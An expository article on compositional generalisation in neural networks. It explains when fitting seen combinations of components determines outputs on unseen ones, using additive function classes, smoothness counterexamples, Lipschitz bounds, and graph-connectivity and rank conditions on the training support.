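# Compositional generalisation in neural networks: when a fit on seen combinations forces correct behaviour on unseen ones

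## Components, combinations and the question

Compositional generalisation is the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?* (Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who has only seen penguins on snow but will recognise one in a desert. In the test case from *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026), someone who can follow "jump twice after run" and "run and turn left" can also follow "jump twice and turn left".

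A neural network may or may not manage the same thing. It is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training changes the weights until the outputs match a set of examples. Many different functions match the same examples but can give different outputs on all other inputs. So a good fit on the combinations in the examples does not by itself determine what the network will do with an unseen one. When does the fit guarantee correct outputs on unseen combinations? There are precise answers, and each starts by restricting which functions the true function and the network can be.

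### Two sprites on a black canvas

*Compositional Generalization from First Principles* (Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues, 2023) uses images simple enough to describe completely. Each image shows two sprites (small drawn shapes) on a black canvas, and each sprite has its own position, shape, size and colour. The drawing program renders each sprite on a separate canvas and then lays one canvas over the other.

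The separately varying parts of an input are its *components* (many papers say slots, factors or concepts). The obvious choice here is two components, the first sprite and the second. The value of a component is the full description of that sprite, such as a red circle at the top left. A *combination* is one choice of value for every component, which here means one whole image. If we ignore size for simplicity and let each sprite have three positions, two shapes and three colours, there are 18 values per sprite and 18 × 18 = 324 combinations.

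The *training support* is the set of combinations that can occur in training. Wiedemer and colleagues chose one in which at least one of the two sprites always has a fixed base appearance, while the other varies freely. In the small version this gives 18 + 18 − 1 = 35 images, subtracting one because the image with both sprites in their base form would otherwise count twice. All 18 values of each sprite appear among the 35.

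The *full product set* contains every combination formed by choosing, for each component, one of the values it takes anywhere in training. If S is the training support and Zₖ is the set of values that component k takes in S, the full product set is Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_K. Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, call it the Cartesian-product extension of S. For the sprites, it contains all 324 images. An *unseen combination* is a member of the full product set outside the training support, so the sprites have 324 − 35 = 289 unseen combinations.

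The support can be smaller still if each value of the first sprite occurs with only one value of the second, and vice versa. Training then has 18 combinations, while the full product set still has 324. Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2024), in *Interaction Asymmetry*, use the continuous version of this extreme case, where the support is a curve in a high-dimensional space, to argue that a model can generalise from the support to the full set only if the function is restricted. The definition of support does not depend on frequency, so an image that appears once in a million draws belongs to it as much as a common one does.

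Some combinations in the full product set may make no sense. For example, two solid balls cannot occupy the same spot at once, even if each has been there at some time. To guarantee that the new images will be reasonable, Lachapelle and colleagues therefore also have to assume that every combination in the product is reasonable. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) study step-by-step reasoning in language models. They allow a target set smaller than the full product, which excludes incompatible combinations.

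The *true function* f maps each combination to its correct output. For the sprites, f is the drawing program. The *model* g is the function that training produces, and it is meant to match f. A *function class* is a set of functions that f, g or both are assumed to belong to. For now, the model receives the component values directly, as a list of positions, shapes and colours. A network that receives only images must also infer the components, which is harder.

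### Unseen combinations and unseen values

Suppose the sprites in training are 10, 20 or 40 pixels wide. If no training image puts a 10-pixel circle next to a 40-pixel square, that pair is an unseen combination. A 30-pixel sprite is new in a different way, because no training image contains a sprite of that width. The model would have to interpolate between 20 and 40 pixels, and for a 60-pixel sprite it would have to extrapolate beyond the largest width in training.

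Wiedemer and colleagues call a problem compositional only if each component takes the same values in testing as in training, and they set interpolation and extrapolation aside. *Toward Compositional Generalization in Object-Oriented World Modeling* (2022), about models that predict how scenes of objects change, likewise uses the term for unseen scenes of known objects but not for unseen objects.

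In a table with a row for each value of the first component and a column for each value of the second, an unseen combination is an empty cell whose row and column both have entries elsewhere. An unseen value is an entirely empty row or column. The training data contain information about both values that meet in the empty cell. For an empty row, any information about the missing value has to come from a relation among the values themselves, such as 30 lying between 20 and 40, and words or object categories may have no such relation.

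Whether a test input contains an unseen value or an unseen combination of seen values can depend on how we divide the input into components. Suppose the training data contains green circles and red squares but no green squares. If the whole sprite is one component, a green square is an unseen value. If colour and shape are separate components, it is an unseen combination of two seen values. The finer division avoids the unseen value but requires a further assumption about how colour and shape combine.

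### A table with one missing cell

The smallest interesting case has two components with two values each, and three known cells.

| | b0 | b1 |
|---|---|---|
| **a0** | 1 | 2 |
| **a1** | 3 | ? |

Assume first that f is an *additive function*, a sum of functions of one component each: f(a, b) = u(a) + v(b). Then the missing cell follows from the other three:

f(a1, b1) = f(a1, b0) + f(a0, b1) − f(a0, b0) = 3 + 2 − 1 = 4.

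The step works because the terms u(a0) and v(b0) cancel. The prediction depends only on the sums of u and v, which training fixes without fixing u and v themselves. For example, adding 5 to every value of u and subtracting 5 from every value of v leaves every sum unchanged.

If f is instead a product, f(a, b) = u(a) × v(b), the missing cell is 3 × 2 / 1 = 6. When all the entries are positive, this is equivalent to the additive argument, because the logarithm of a product is a sum. Lachapelle and colleagues use the same trick to extend their additive results to multiplicative functions. Zeros can leave the missing cell undetermined. If the known cells were 0, 0 and 3 instead of 1, 2 and 3 respectively, u(a0) would have to be zero, so the first row would not constrain v(b1) and the missing cell could be anything.

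With no rule at all, any number fits. Code a0 and b0 as 0, and a1 and b1 as 1, and write

f(a, b) = 1 + 2a + b + c·ab.

This formula reproduces the three known cells for every value of c, because ab is zero in all three. The missing cell equals 4 + c, so c = 0 gives the additive answer and c = 2 gives the multiplicative one. More samples from the three known cells would not help determine c.

Whether a rule determines the unseen cells also depends on which cells are in training. In an example from Kong and colleagues, a problem statement can include either, both or neither of two requirements, and training contains each requirement alone but never both together. If the case with neither is also missing, only the cells worth 2 and 3 remain in the table above. The additive rule then fixes the sum of the two missing cells at 5, but not their individual values.

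A function class is *determined by the support* if any two of its members that agree on the training support also agree on the full product set, including every unseen combination. Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues state nearly the same condition, though theirs also lets the model reorder and relabel the components. They say the condition is needed because, as the table shows, no amount of training data can distinguish two candidate functions that agree on everything in training and differ elsewhere.

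The true function and the model both have to be in the class. If the true answer is 6 and the model is additive, the model fits the three known cells perfectly and returns 4 for the fourth. If the true function is additive but the model is unrestricted, the fit does not determine the fourth cell. The three known cells are not enough to tell whether the true function is additive, so the restriction has to come from knowledge of how the data arise.

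That knowledge is available for the sprites. As long as they do not overlap, an image is the pixel-by-pixel sum of one picture for each sprite, with black counting as zero. The image of two new sprites then equals the image with only the first one new, plus the image with only the second one new, minus the image with both in their base form. Where sprites overlap, a pixel shows only the one in front, so the sum is wrong. The additive rule also fails within a single sprite, because a pixel's red value is the amount of red in the colour *multiplied* by one if the pixel lies inside the shape and by zero if it does not. The rule therefore works when the image is divided into two sprites, but not when it is divided further into colours and shapes. Lachapelle and colleagues describe this as a trade-off: a finer division gives a tighter guarantee but admits fewer functions. An ordinary network with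 no such rule built in fitted Wiedemer and colleagues' training images almost perfectly but failed on the unseen pairs.

### Where the question comes from

The question is older than this mathematics. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued against the view that the mind is, at the level of thoughts, a neural network (then called a "connectionist" model). Their evidence was that mental abilities come in families, a property they called systematicity. A native English speaker who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. Someone who had learned English from an enormous phrase book might be able to say only one of these, because any part of a phrase book can be learned without the rest. Fodor and Pylyshyn granted that vocabulary is like a phrase book, since someone can know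 the word "cat" without knowing "deciduous conifer". Sentences are different because they have parts. A speaker who knows that "John" and "the girl" are noun phrases and that "loves" is a transitive verb can form all the sentences they allow. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that thoughts must have parts as well, and that a network could at most be the machinery that runs a system of symbols, since nothing in the nature of a network ties the ability to represent one thought to the ability to represent a related one.

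Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) still defend the argument in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*. They imagine a language of exactly four sentences, aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb, which is again a two-by-two table. A plain list could store the language, but it would not explain why every speaker has all four sentences and nobody has only three. They think the original debate was about that explanation, which good behaviour on new sentences does not provide. They admit that one can contrive a grammar that leaves out a sentence, but it needs an extra clause. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) disagree in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* Critics have long replied that specialised networks can be more systematic, and people less systematic, than Fodor and Pylyshyn thought. Griffiths and colleagues add that large language models have narrowed the remaining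 gap to its smallest yet.

We can use Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument without settling what human minds are like. They wanted a reason why competence in some cases brings competence in others, and a function class gives such a reason if each function in it is determined by its values on the support. A network without this restriction may still fill in the fourth cell correctly, but something else must explain why, perhaps the way training works.

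### How small the seen share is

This matters partly because training data cannot cover every combination. With k components of n values each, there are nᵏ combinations, so 5 components with 10 values each make 100,000. A training set with 1,000 distinct combinations covers one per cent of them. Showing every value of each component while the others stay at fixed base values takes only 46 combinations: the base itself, plus nine alternatives for each of the five components. A sixth component raises this number to 55 and the total to a million.

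Real data sets also lack many combinations. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, tabulated which adjectives occur with which nouns in LAION-400M, a collection of some 400 million captioned images, and found most cells of the table empty. Plausible pairs such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple" were rare or absent.

Ordinary test sets also contain many such gaps. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) examined CLIP, a family of models that learn to match images with text. In two standard test collections, between 17 and 44 per cent of the samples for finding an image from its caption contained objects that had never all occurred together in the model's training data. For finding the caption from the image, the share was 89 to 98 per cent. These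 figures probably overstate the novelty. The count includes an object only if both the caption and an automatic image tagger mention it, so it misses many background objects, and three objects that never appeared together may still have appeared in pairs. CLIP still did nearly as well on these samples as on the others. Together with the failure on two sprites, this result shows that neural networks sometimes generalise to new combinations and sometimes do not.

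Each case has to be judged on its own details, in the following order. The first step is to list the components and the combinations that appear in training, and then to choose a restriction that the true function can plausibly satisfy. Smoothness is too weak, while additivity and limits on how strongly components interact do better. One then checks that the seen combinations are enough to determine the function under that restriction. Because a real network never fits its data exactly, one also has to ask how far a small error on the seen combinations can grow on the unseen ones. If the network must find the components for itself, one also checks whether it has found the right ones. After that, one either builds the restriction into the network or finds out what an ordinary network does without it. Finally, one tests the model on combinations held back from training.

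## Why smoothness does not settle the unseen combinations

In the two-by-two table, the missing cell could hold any number because no rule connected it to the other three. Most real functions seem less arbitrary. If a sprite moves slightly to the right, for example, the image changes slightly. But even with a great many examples, smoothness alone leaves as much freedom on the unseen combinations as no rule at all, and a limit on steepness helps only close to the training support.

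### What the criterion demands

A class is determined by the training support S if any two members that agree on S also agree on every unseen combination. This is quicker to check when the difference of any two members is also a member, as with additive functions or polynomials of degree at most three. Such a class is determined by S exactly when every member that is zero on S is also zero on the full product set.

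If two members agree on S, their difference belongs to the class and is zero on S. If only the zero function is zero on S, the two members are therefore equal everywhere. Conversely, suppose some member g is zero on S but nonzero somewhere else. The zero function, g − g, is also a member, and it agrees with g on S but not everywhere. In the two-by-two table, an additive function that is zero in three cells is also zero in the fourth. The function c·ab, with c ≠ 0, is zero in the same three cells but equals c in the fourth, so if a class closed under differences contains it, the values in those three cells do not determine the fourth.

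Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues need a more forgiving version, because their networks have to find the components in images. Such a network may store the first sprite where the drawing program stores the second, or measure positions in other units, and neither is a mistake. Write h(z) for the combination z after one has reordered its components and relabelled the values of each component one-to-one. Their condition on a class F is that for all f¹ and f² in F:

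if f¹(h(z)) = f²(z) for every z in the training support, then f¹(h(z)) = f²(z) for every unseen combination z.

The same h has to work in both places. If the network receives the component values directly, h changes nothing and the plain condition applies.

No training procedure can get around a failure of this condition. If f¹ and f² agree on the support, they produce the same examples, so a procedure run with the same random numbers returns the same model whichever function is true. Suppose f¹ and f² give 4 and 10 for some unseen combination. A model that returns 7 is off by 3 either way, and any other answer is off by more than 3 for one of the two. This holds for networks of any size, and testing on fresh examples from the support does not reveal the error, because f¹ and f² agree there.

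Li (2025), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks*, gives a small example in which smoothness plays no part. The output is (x₁ ⊕ x₂) ⊕ x₃, where each x is 0 or 1 and ⊕ ("exclusive or") gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 otherwise. Training covers six of the eight possible inputs, leaving out 100 and 110. Four functions fit the six examples, one for each way of assigning outputs to the two missing inputs.

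Li requires the model to compute an intermediate value from x₁ and x₂ and then combine it with x₃, and allows the intermediate value to take only two values. The training inputs with x₃ = 1 require different outputs for the pairs 00 and 11 than for 01 and 10, so 00 and 11 must share one intermediate value, and 01 and 10 the other. The output for 100 must therefore equal the output for 010, and the output for 110 must equal the output for 000. Both 010 and 000 are in training. If the intermediate value could differ for each of the four pairs, the model would have the right layout, but all four ways of filling the gaps would still be possible.

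Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theory for Compositional Generalization*, prove a general result of this kind. They consider every possible rule that relates the examples of one combination to those of another. If two learning methods fit the seen combinations perfectly and search equally large sets of functions, they have the same total chance of recovering the true rule, summed over all the rules. In the exclusive-or case, any method that fits the six examples is right about both gaps for exactly one of the four possible truths. The theorem means that a method can gain on some rules only by losing on others. It does not mean that all methods do equally well on problems people care about, because the sum gives a contrived rule as much weight as a natural one.

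### A bump that no training example reveals

The simplest bad model equals f on the support and f + c on every unseen combination, so it has zero training error but is wrong by c everywhere else. *On Provable Length and Compositional Generalization* (Ahuja and Mansouri, 2024) uses this model to explain why its guarantees need networks of limited capacity. The model jumps where the support ends, so a smoothness requirement would exclude it, but we can remove the jump.

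Let two components each range from 0 to 2, and let S contain the combinations in which at least one of them is at most 1. Each component takes all of its values somewhere in S, so the full product set is the whole square. The unseen combinations fill the quarter of the square in which both components exceed 1. Let the true function be f = z₁ + z₂, and define

b(t) = exp(−1/(t − 1)) for t above 1, and b(t) = 0 otherwise.

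This function is infinitely differentiable, even at t = 1. As t comes down to 1, exp(−1/(t − 1)) shrinks faster than any power of t − 1, so all the derivatives of b are zero there and the two pieces join smoothly. Now add a multiple of b(z₁)·b(z₂) to f:

f_A(z₁, z₂) = z₁ + z₂ + A·b(z₁)·b(z₂).

On S, at least one of the two factors is zero, so the values do not change. At (2, 2), each factor is exp(−1), about 0.368, so the value changes by about 0.135·A.

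| A | (1, 2), seen | (1.5, 1.5), unseen | (2, 2), unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 3 | 3.18 | 5.35 |
| 100 | 3 | 4.83 | 17.53 |
| −100 | 3 | 1.17 | −9.53 |

The value at (2, 2) can be any number. Setting A to about 709, for example, makes it 100. The infinitely differentiable functions therefore fail the criterion, because they include the added bump, which is zero on S but not everywhere. Stricter kinds of smoothness can exclude the bump. Analytic functions, which equal a power series around every point, satisfy the criterion exactly, but tiny errors on the support can grow enormously beyond it.

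A neural network can produce the same effect with a single unit. A rectified linear unit, a common type, outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that is positive and zero otherwise. In S, z₁ + z₂ is at most 3, so a unit that computes max(0, z₁ + z₂ − 3) outputs zero on all the training data. At (2, 2) it outputs 1, so adding A times its output changes the prediction there by A. Dong and Ma (2022) make the general point in *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains* that even two-layer networks have no guarantee outside the support without further assumptions.

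The existence of such a model does not mean that training would produce it. Ahuja and Mansouri acknowledge this about their own example, and write that a fuller argument would show that gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting the weights step by step to reduce the error, can reach a model that fails. Gradient descent did reach one in the sprite experiment of Wiedemer and colleagues. They measured success by R², which is 1 for perfect images and 0 for a model that always returns the average image. Their ordinary network scored 0.948 on new images drawn from the training support and −0.500 over all combinations. The same network scored 0.931 after training on random combinations from the full set, so the failure was not due to a lack of capacity.

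In *Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression*, Wei, Zampetakis and Sous (2026) take a class of possible errors, where an error is the true function minus the model. They use the largest ratio, over that class, of an error's mean square on the new region to its mean square on the training region. If the class contains the bump, the denominator can be zero while the numerator is positive, so the ratio has no upper limit. A small training error then gives no information about the error elsewhere.

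### What a limit on steepness buys

A function is *L-Lipschitz* if its output changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs. Suppose the true function and the model are both L-Lipschitz and agree on the support. At an unseen combination a distance d from the nearest seen one, each function is within L·d of the value they share at the seen combination, so the two differ by at most 2·L·d.

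This is useful if the gaps in the support are small. Take f = z₁ + z₂ with L = 2, and suppose training covers the whole square except the corner where both components exceed 1.9. The point (2, 2) is 0.1 away from the seen combination (1.9, 2). The model and f differ at (2, 2) by at most 2 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.4, so the model's output is between 3.6 and 4.4, which is accurate enough for many purposes.

With the original support, the seen combinations nearest to (2, 2) are (1, 2) and (2, 1), both at distance 1, so the bound becomes 2 × 2 × 1 = 4. Since f ranges only from 0 to 4 over the whole square, an error bound of 4 allows every value in that range. The steepness limit rules out large bumps, such as A = 100. But A = 3 stays within the limit and still moves the value at (2, 2) by 0.41, so the criterion fails as before.

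Unseen combinations are often far from the support because they can differ from every seen one in several components at once. Suppose training changes only one of K components at a time from its base value, by one unit. The combination in which all K have changed is then √(K − 1) from the nearest seen one, which is 2 for five components and 3 for ten. Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the danger zone*, find the same square-root growth when test inputs fill a slightly larger cube than the training inputs. If each side grows from 1 to 1 + δ, the distance between the two sets is about δ√d in d dimensions, and they conclude that bounds of this type are meaningful only for small shifts. For words or object categories, even the distance is arbitrary, since it depends on how one codes them as numbers.

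An empty bound does not mean the network will fail, however. Adcock and colleagues also trained networks on a formula for the weight of an aircraft wing and on a fluid-flow problem. Errors outside the training region kept falling as they added training data, even though the distance was large.

The bound also needs a value for L that holds on the unseen region, and data from the support cannot supply one. Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, therefore make an explicit assumption, which in its simplest form is that the slope in any given direction never leaves the range it has on the support. They use it to compute a lower and an upper limit for the function at each unseen point, and show that predicting the midpoint minimises the worst-case error. They also prove that functions obeying the assumption can come arbitrarily close to either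 limit, so only a further assumption could tighten the limits.

For f = z₁ + z₂ the two limits are equal. The slope in any given direction is constant on S, so under the assumption it must be constant everywhere, and the value at (2, 2) must be 4. But if the true function contains the bump, the data are the same, so the calculation still gives 4.

### Smooth maps with a smooth inverse

Theories about images usually assume that the function that turns component values into an image is not just smooth but a *diffeomorphism*, meaning that it also has a smooth inverse. Different combinations then always give different images, so the components can in principle be recovered from the image. Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues start from this assumption and call the resulting class of functions "far too large" to satisfy their condition.

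The bump b gives two smooth maps that agree on all of S but differ outside it. The first returns its input (z₁, z₂) unchanged, and the second returns (z₁ + A·b(z₁)·b(z₂), z₂) with A positive. The second map has a smooth inverse, because its first output always increases with z₁ when z₂ is fixed, and its second output is z₂ itself. At (2, 2) the first map gives (2, 2), and the second, with A = 10, gives (3.35, 2). If the outputs were the positions of two sprites, the second map would push the first sprite to the right whenever both components exceed 1. Relabelling cannot remove the difference, because every value of each component occurs in S, so the agreement there already fixes all the labels.

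Assuming something about how the component values are distributed, for instance that they are statistically independent once some further variable is known, does not help either. Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues point out that such assumptions can be enough for a network to find the right components in its training data, but not for it to handle new combinations. Assumptions about which inputs occur do not determine what the function does with inputs that never occur.

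### Truth and model must both obey the restriction

As in the two-by-two table, an additive model that fits the seen combinations exactly is wrong on some of the unseen ones if the truth is not additive. With f_A and A = 100 as the truth, it returns 4 at (2, 2) instead of 17.53. People often train several networks from different random starting weights and treat agreement as a reason to trust the prediction. Additive networks that fit the seen combinations exactly would all return 4 here, because additivity allows only one answer, so comparing them would not expose the error.

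Pfister and Bühlmann show the same thing with noisy data on a single variable, where the test inputs are unseen values. They fitted a straight line to each of two data sets, one from a linear function and one from a curved function. The typical errors on the observed range were 0.31 and 0.30, but beyond that range the line was right for the first data set and misleading for the second.

For the sprites, knowledge of the drawing program justified the restriction. Wei and colleagues had similar knowledge in one of their five cases, a magnet whose energy they predicted on the far side of a phase transition. Physical theory gives the energy near the transition as a low-degree polynomial. They also used low-degree polynomials for the other four transitions, but without a justification in advance. In four of the five cases, polynomials predicted the unobserved side better than an ordinary network,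 although the network had fitted the observed side to numerical precision. In the fifth, a fluid layer heated from below, the network had the lowest error of all the methods.

The restriction must also hold on the unseen combinations. A common way to impose additivity is to add a penalty to the training error for any mixed derivative, that is, for any change in the effect of one component as another varies. A penalty computed only at the training combinations is unaffected by the bump, because the mixed derivative of A·b(z₁)·b(z₂) is A·b′(z₁)·b′(z₂), which is zero on all of S. The penalty must therefore be computed at unseen combinations too. This is possible when the model takes component values as its input, because the seen values can be recombined freely and the penalty does not require the correct output. Alternatively, a model built as a sum of separate networks, one for each component,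 is additive everywhere.

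## Additive functions: which seen combinations are enough

A model built from separate networks, one for each component, is additive:

f(z) = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + … + f_K(z_K).

The terms can be functions of any shape, and a component may consist of several numbers, such as the horizontal and vertical position of a sprite. *A New Analysis of Variance Model for Non-additive Data* (Mandel, 1971) called additivity the simplest structure a two-way table of measurements can have. Additivity replaces one function of two variables with two functions of one variable each, and the training data can include every value of each variable even when they cannot include every pair of values.

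A smooth f is additive exactly when every mixed second derivative ∂²f/∂zᵢ∂zⱼ, with zᵢ and zⱼ in different components, is zero. If f is additive, differentiating the sum with respect to zᵢ leaves only the term for that component, which does not contain zⱼ, so the second derivative is zero. Lachapelle and colleagues prove the converse by integration. If the mixed derivatives are zero, the slope along one component does not depend on the others, so the total change between a base point and z is a sum with one term per component. Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues call the condition on the derivatives "at most first-order interaction". Two components may affect the same pixel, but neither may affect how the pixel depends on the other.

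Zero mixed derivatives guarantee that a function is additive only if its domain has no gaps. Suppose both components take values only in [0, 1] and [2, 3], and let f be 1 when z₁ is in the upper interval and z₂ in the lower, and 0 otherwise. All derivatives of f are zero, but f is not additive. Penalising mixed derivatives at those values would therefore not impose additivity, but summing separate networks, one for each component, would.

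For words and other values without derivatives, we can use the difference rule that filled the missing cell of the two-by-two table. For every a, b, a0 and b0,

f(a, b) = f(a, b0) + f(a0, b) − f(a0, b0).

With K components, an additive model's output at z is the sum of its outputs at the K combinations that each take one component from z and the rest from the base, minus K − 1 times its output at the base. In the bump example, every additive model that fits the seen combinations therefore returns f(2, 1) + f(1, 2) − f(1, 1) = 3 + 3 − 2 = 4 at (2, 2).

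### Chains through a two-component table

The difference rule needs three seen corners of a rectangle whose fourth corner is the cell we want. Often we haven't seen three such corners, but we can still work out the cell's value in several steps.

| | b1 | b2 | b3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a1** | 1 | ? | ? |
| **a2** | 3 | 6 | ? |
| **a3** | ? | 9 | 15 |

The top right cell is the sum, with alternating signs, of the seen cells on the path from row a1 to column b3: 1 − 3 + 6 − 9 + 15 = 10. The terms for b1, a2, b2 and a3 cancel, leaving only those for a1 and b3.

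Such a chain is a path in the graph that has a node for each component value and an edge for each seen combination. The table above gives the path a1–b1–a2–b2–a3–b3. An additive function of two components is determined by its values on the support exactly when this graph is connected, meaning that a path joins every pair of nodes.

If two additive functions agree on every seen combination, their difference is an additive function g(a, b) = u(a) + v(b) that is zero on those combinations. So v(b) = −u(a) whenever an edge joins a and b. If u is c at one node, v is −c at its neighbours, u is c at theirs, and so on. In a connected graph this reaches every node, so u is c everywhere, v is −c everywhere and g is zero on the whole table.

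If the graph is not connected, pick one of its pieces. Set u = 1 on its rows and v = −1 on its columns, and set both to 0 elsewhere. Every seen combination lies inside a single piece, so g is zero on all of them. Every value occurs in training, so every piece contains at least one row and one column. Where a row of the chosen piece crosses a column of another piece, g equals 1, so the training data do not determine the value there.

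The same argument shows that an unseen cell is determined if its row and column belong to the same piece, and otherwise can take any value. Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, prove the equivalent statement that the determined cells form smaller complete tables, one for each piece.

For the two sprites with 18 values each, the graph has 36 nodes. If each value of the first sprite occurs with only one value of the second, and vice versa, the 18 edges form 18 separate pieces and no unseen image is determined. If the support instead contains every image in which at least one sprite has its base form, it has 35 edges. Each edge touches one of the two base nodes, which are themselves joined, so the graph is connected. A connected graph on 36 nodes needs at least 35 edges, so no smaller support is enough.

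Each further seen combination provides a check on additivity. When all four corners of a rectangle are seen, the two diagonal sums must be equal if the true function is additive. A connected support with 40 of the 324 images would give five independent checks. Passing them is some evidence that the function is additive on the seen combinations, but additivity could still fail on the unseen ones.

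Statisticians knew of this condition long before machine learning researchers did. In a block design, an experimenter compares treatments, such as fertilisers, in batches, such as fields, and a batch need not contain every treatment. Eccleston and Hedayat (1974), in *On the Theory of Connected Designs*, note that a design must be connected to give unbiased estimates of all treatment differences under the additive model. *Introduction to the connected package*, a guide to software that checks for connectedness, has an example with animal herds and genotypes. Herds H1 and H3 share no genotypes with herds H2 and H4, so the data cannot separate all the herd effects from the genotype effects.

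Neural networks face the same limit. In *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (2026), networks learn additive laws from facts about synthetic worlds, and they can keep performing poorly on new combinations however long they train. One reason is that the facts leave a law undetermined, so conflicting solutions satisfy every training constraint. Fixing this requires combinations that connect separate pieces of the graph, often very few, since one is enough to join two pieces. *Stable but Hidden* (2026) argues that, when choosing experiments, knowing which distinctions the observed support leaves open matters more than having a good rule for picking the next measurement. Ordinary estimates of a model's uncertainty may miss those distinctions.

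### Three or more components

With more than two components, an edge can no longer represent a seen combination, so we need linear algebra. We write each combination z as a list σ(z) of zeros and ones, with one entry for every value of every component and a 1 for each value that z contains. In a two-by-two table with entries ordered a0, a1, b0, b1, σ(a1, b0) = (0, 1, 1, 0). If w lists the values of all the terms f₁, …, f_K in the same order, then f(z) = σ(z)·w.

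Suppose the list for an unseen combination z is a weighted sum of the lists for seen ones, σ(z) = Σᵢ αᵢ σ(zᵢ). Then f(z) = Σᵢ αᵢ f(zᵢ), so the data determine the prediction for z. If no such weights exist, some w gives 0 on every seen combination and 1 on z, and adding a multiple of it changes the prediction for z by any amount without affecting the fit. The data therefore determine the prediction for z exactly when such weights exist. The weights always add up to 1, because the entries for the first component add up to 1 in every list.

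An affine combination is a weighted sum whose weights total 1. Mahajan and colleagues call the set of combinations reachable by such sums the *discrete affine hull* of the training support. Their running example is photographs of water birds and land birds on water and land backgrounds. If water birds on land are missing, the list for that combination is the list for land birds on land, minus the list for land birds on water, plus the list for water birds on water.

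For the whole table, we can put the lists of the seen combinations into a matrix, one per row, and compute its rank, the size of the largest set of rows in which no row is a weighted sum of the others in the set. With n_k values for component k, the table is determined exactly when

rank = 1 + (n₁ − 1) + (n₂ − 1) + … + (n_K − 1).

The right-hand side is the number of free parameters in an additive table, one for the base combination and one for each non-base value of each component. It is also the rank of the matrix for the full table, so if the seen rows have this rank, every other row is a weighted sum of them.

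With five components of 10 values each, the matrix must have rank 1 + 5 × 9 = 46. This requires at least 46 rows, so at least 46 of the 100,000 combinations must be seen. A fixed base combination and the 45 combinations that differ from it in exactly one component are enough.

The choice of combinations matters as much as their number. With three components that each take the values 0 and 1, a rank of 4 is needed to determine the function on every combination. Training on 000, 100, 011 and 111 covers both values of each component and varies the first independently, but the rank is only 3 because the second and third always change together. If we add 10 to the output whenever the second component is 1 and subtract 10 whenever the third is 1, the training outputs stay the same but the prediction for 010 rises by 10. The same change shifts the predictions for the other three unseen combinations,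 so training determines none of the four.

Four other combinations, 000, 011, 101 and 110, do have rank 4, and the prediction for 111 is

f(111) = ½·[f(011) + f(101) + f(110) − f(000)].

We can sometimes tell that the table is determined without computing the rank. Two seen combinations are linked if they differ in a single component. If every value occurs in training and these links connect all the seen combinations, the table is determined, because each link gives the difference between the contributions of two values of one component, and chains of links connect all the values of that component. The table can also be determined when the seen combinations are not connected. In the last example, any two of the four combinations differ in two components, so there are no links, but the rank is still sufficient.

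The combinations can be chosen at random if there are enough of them. Mahajan and colleagues consider m components with d values each and show that 2cd(m + 1 + ln d) random draws determine the whole table with probability at least 1 − 1/c. For five components with 10 values each, c = 10 gives a 90 per cent guarantee from about 1,660 draws, under 2 per cent of the table. While at most half the table is determined, each new draw has at least an even chance of raising the rank. Once more than half is determined, the missing rank is at most 2d times the share of the table still undetermined, so few more rank-raising draws are needed. The last inequality in the proof is loose, so far fewer draws will probably be enough in practice.

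These conditions concern the function a model computes, whatever its design, so they also apply to kernel models that behave additively. Kernel models predict from similarity to the training examples.

### Continuous components

Chains work just as well when a component has infinitely many values, but for continuous components such as position and size, one can also argue from derivatives. Lachapelle and colleagues do this for *decoders*, functions that turn component values into images. They assume that the training support is *regularly closed*, meaning that it equals its interior together with the boundary of that interior, which excludes bare curves and isolated points. They also assume that it is *path-connected*, meaning that one can move continuously between any two seen combinations without leaving the support.

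The idea of the proof is easiest to see if the model receives the true component values. Suppose the true function f₁ + f₂ and the model g₁ + g₂ agree on the support. Around an interior point we can vary z₁ alone, so g₁ and f₁ have the same derivative there. Integrating along a path inside the support shows that g₁ − f₁ is the same constant c₁ at every value z₁ takes in training. Likewise, g₂ − f₂ is a constant c₂, and c₁ + c₂ = 0 because the two functions agree on the support. Each difference involves only one component, so we can add them for any combination in the full product set, even if the two values never occurred together in training. The constants cancel, so the model equals the true function on the whole product set.

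The theorem itself covers a harder case, in which the model is given only images and must learn its own code for the components. The true and learned decoders must both be additive and smooth with a smooth inverse, and each of their terms must give different outputs for different values. The encoder, which maps images to codes, must be continuous, and the model must reconstruct the training images perfectly. Then each learned term equals one true term, up to a relabelling of that component's values and an added constant, and the constants again sum to zero. The learned decoder therefore matches the true one on the full product set.

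For this version the true decoder must also be "sufficiently nonlinear". At every seen combination, the first and second derivatives of its terms, each written as a list of pixel changes, must be linearly independent. This rules out linear decoders, with which the model could mix the components in its code and still reconstruct every image. Lachapelle and colleagues checked the condition numerically on a program that draws two coloured balls at varying heights. On a scale from 0 (dependent) to 1 (fully independent), the lowest value was about 0.97.

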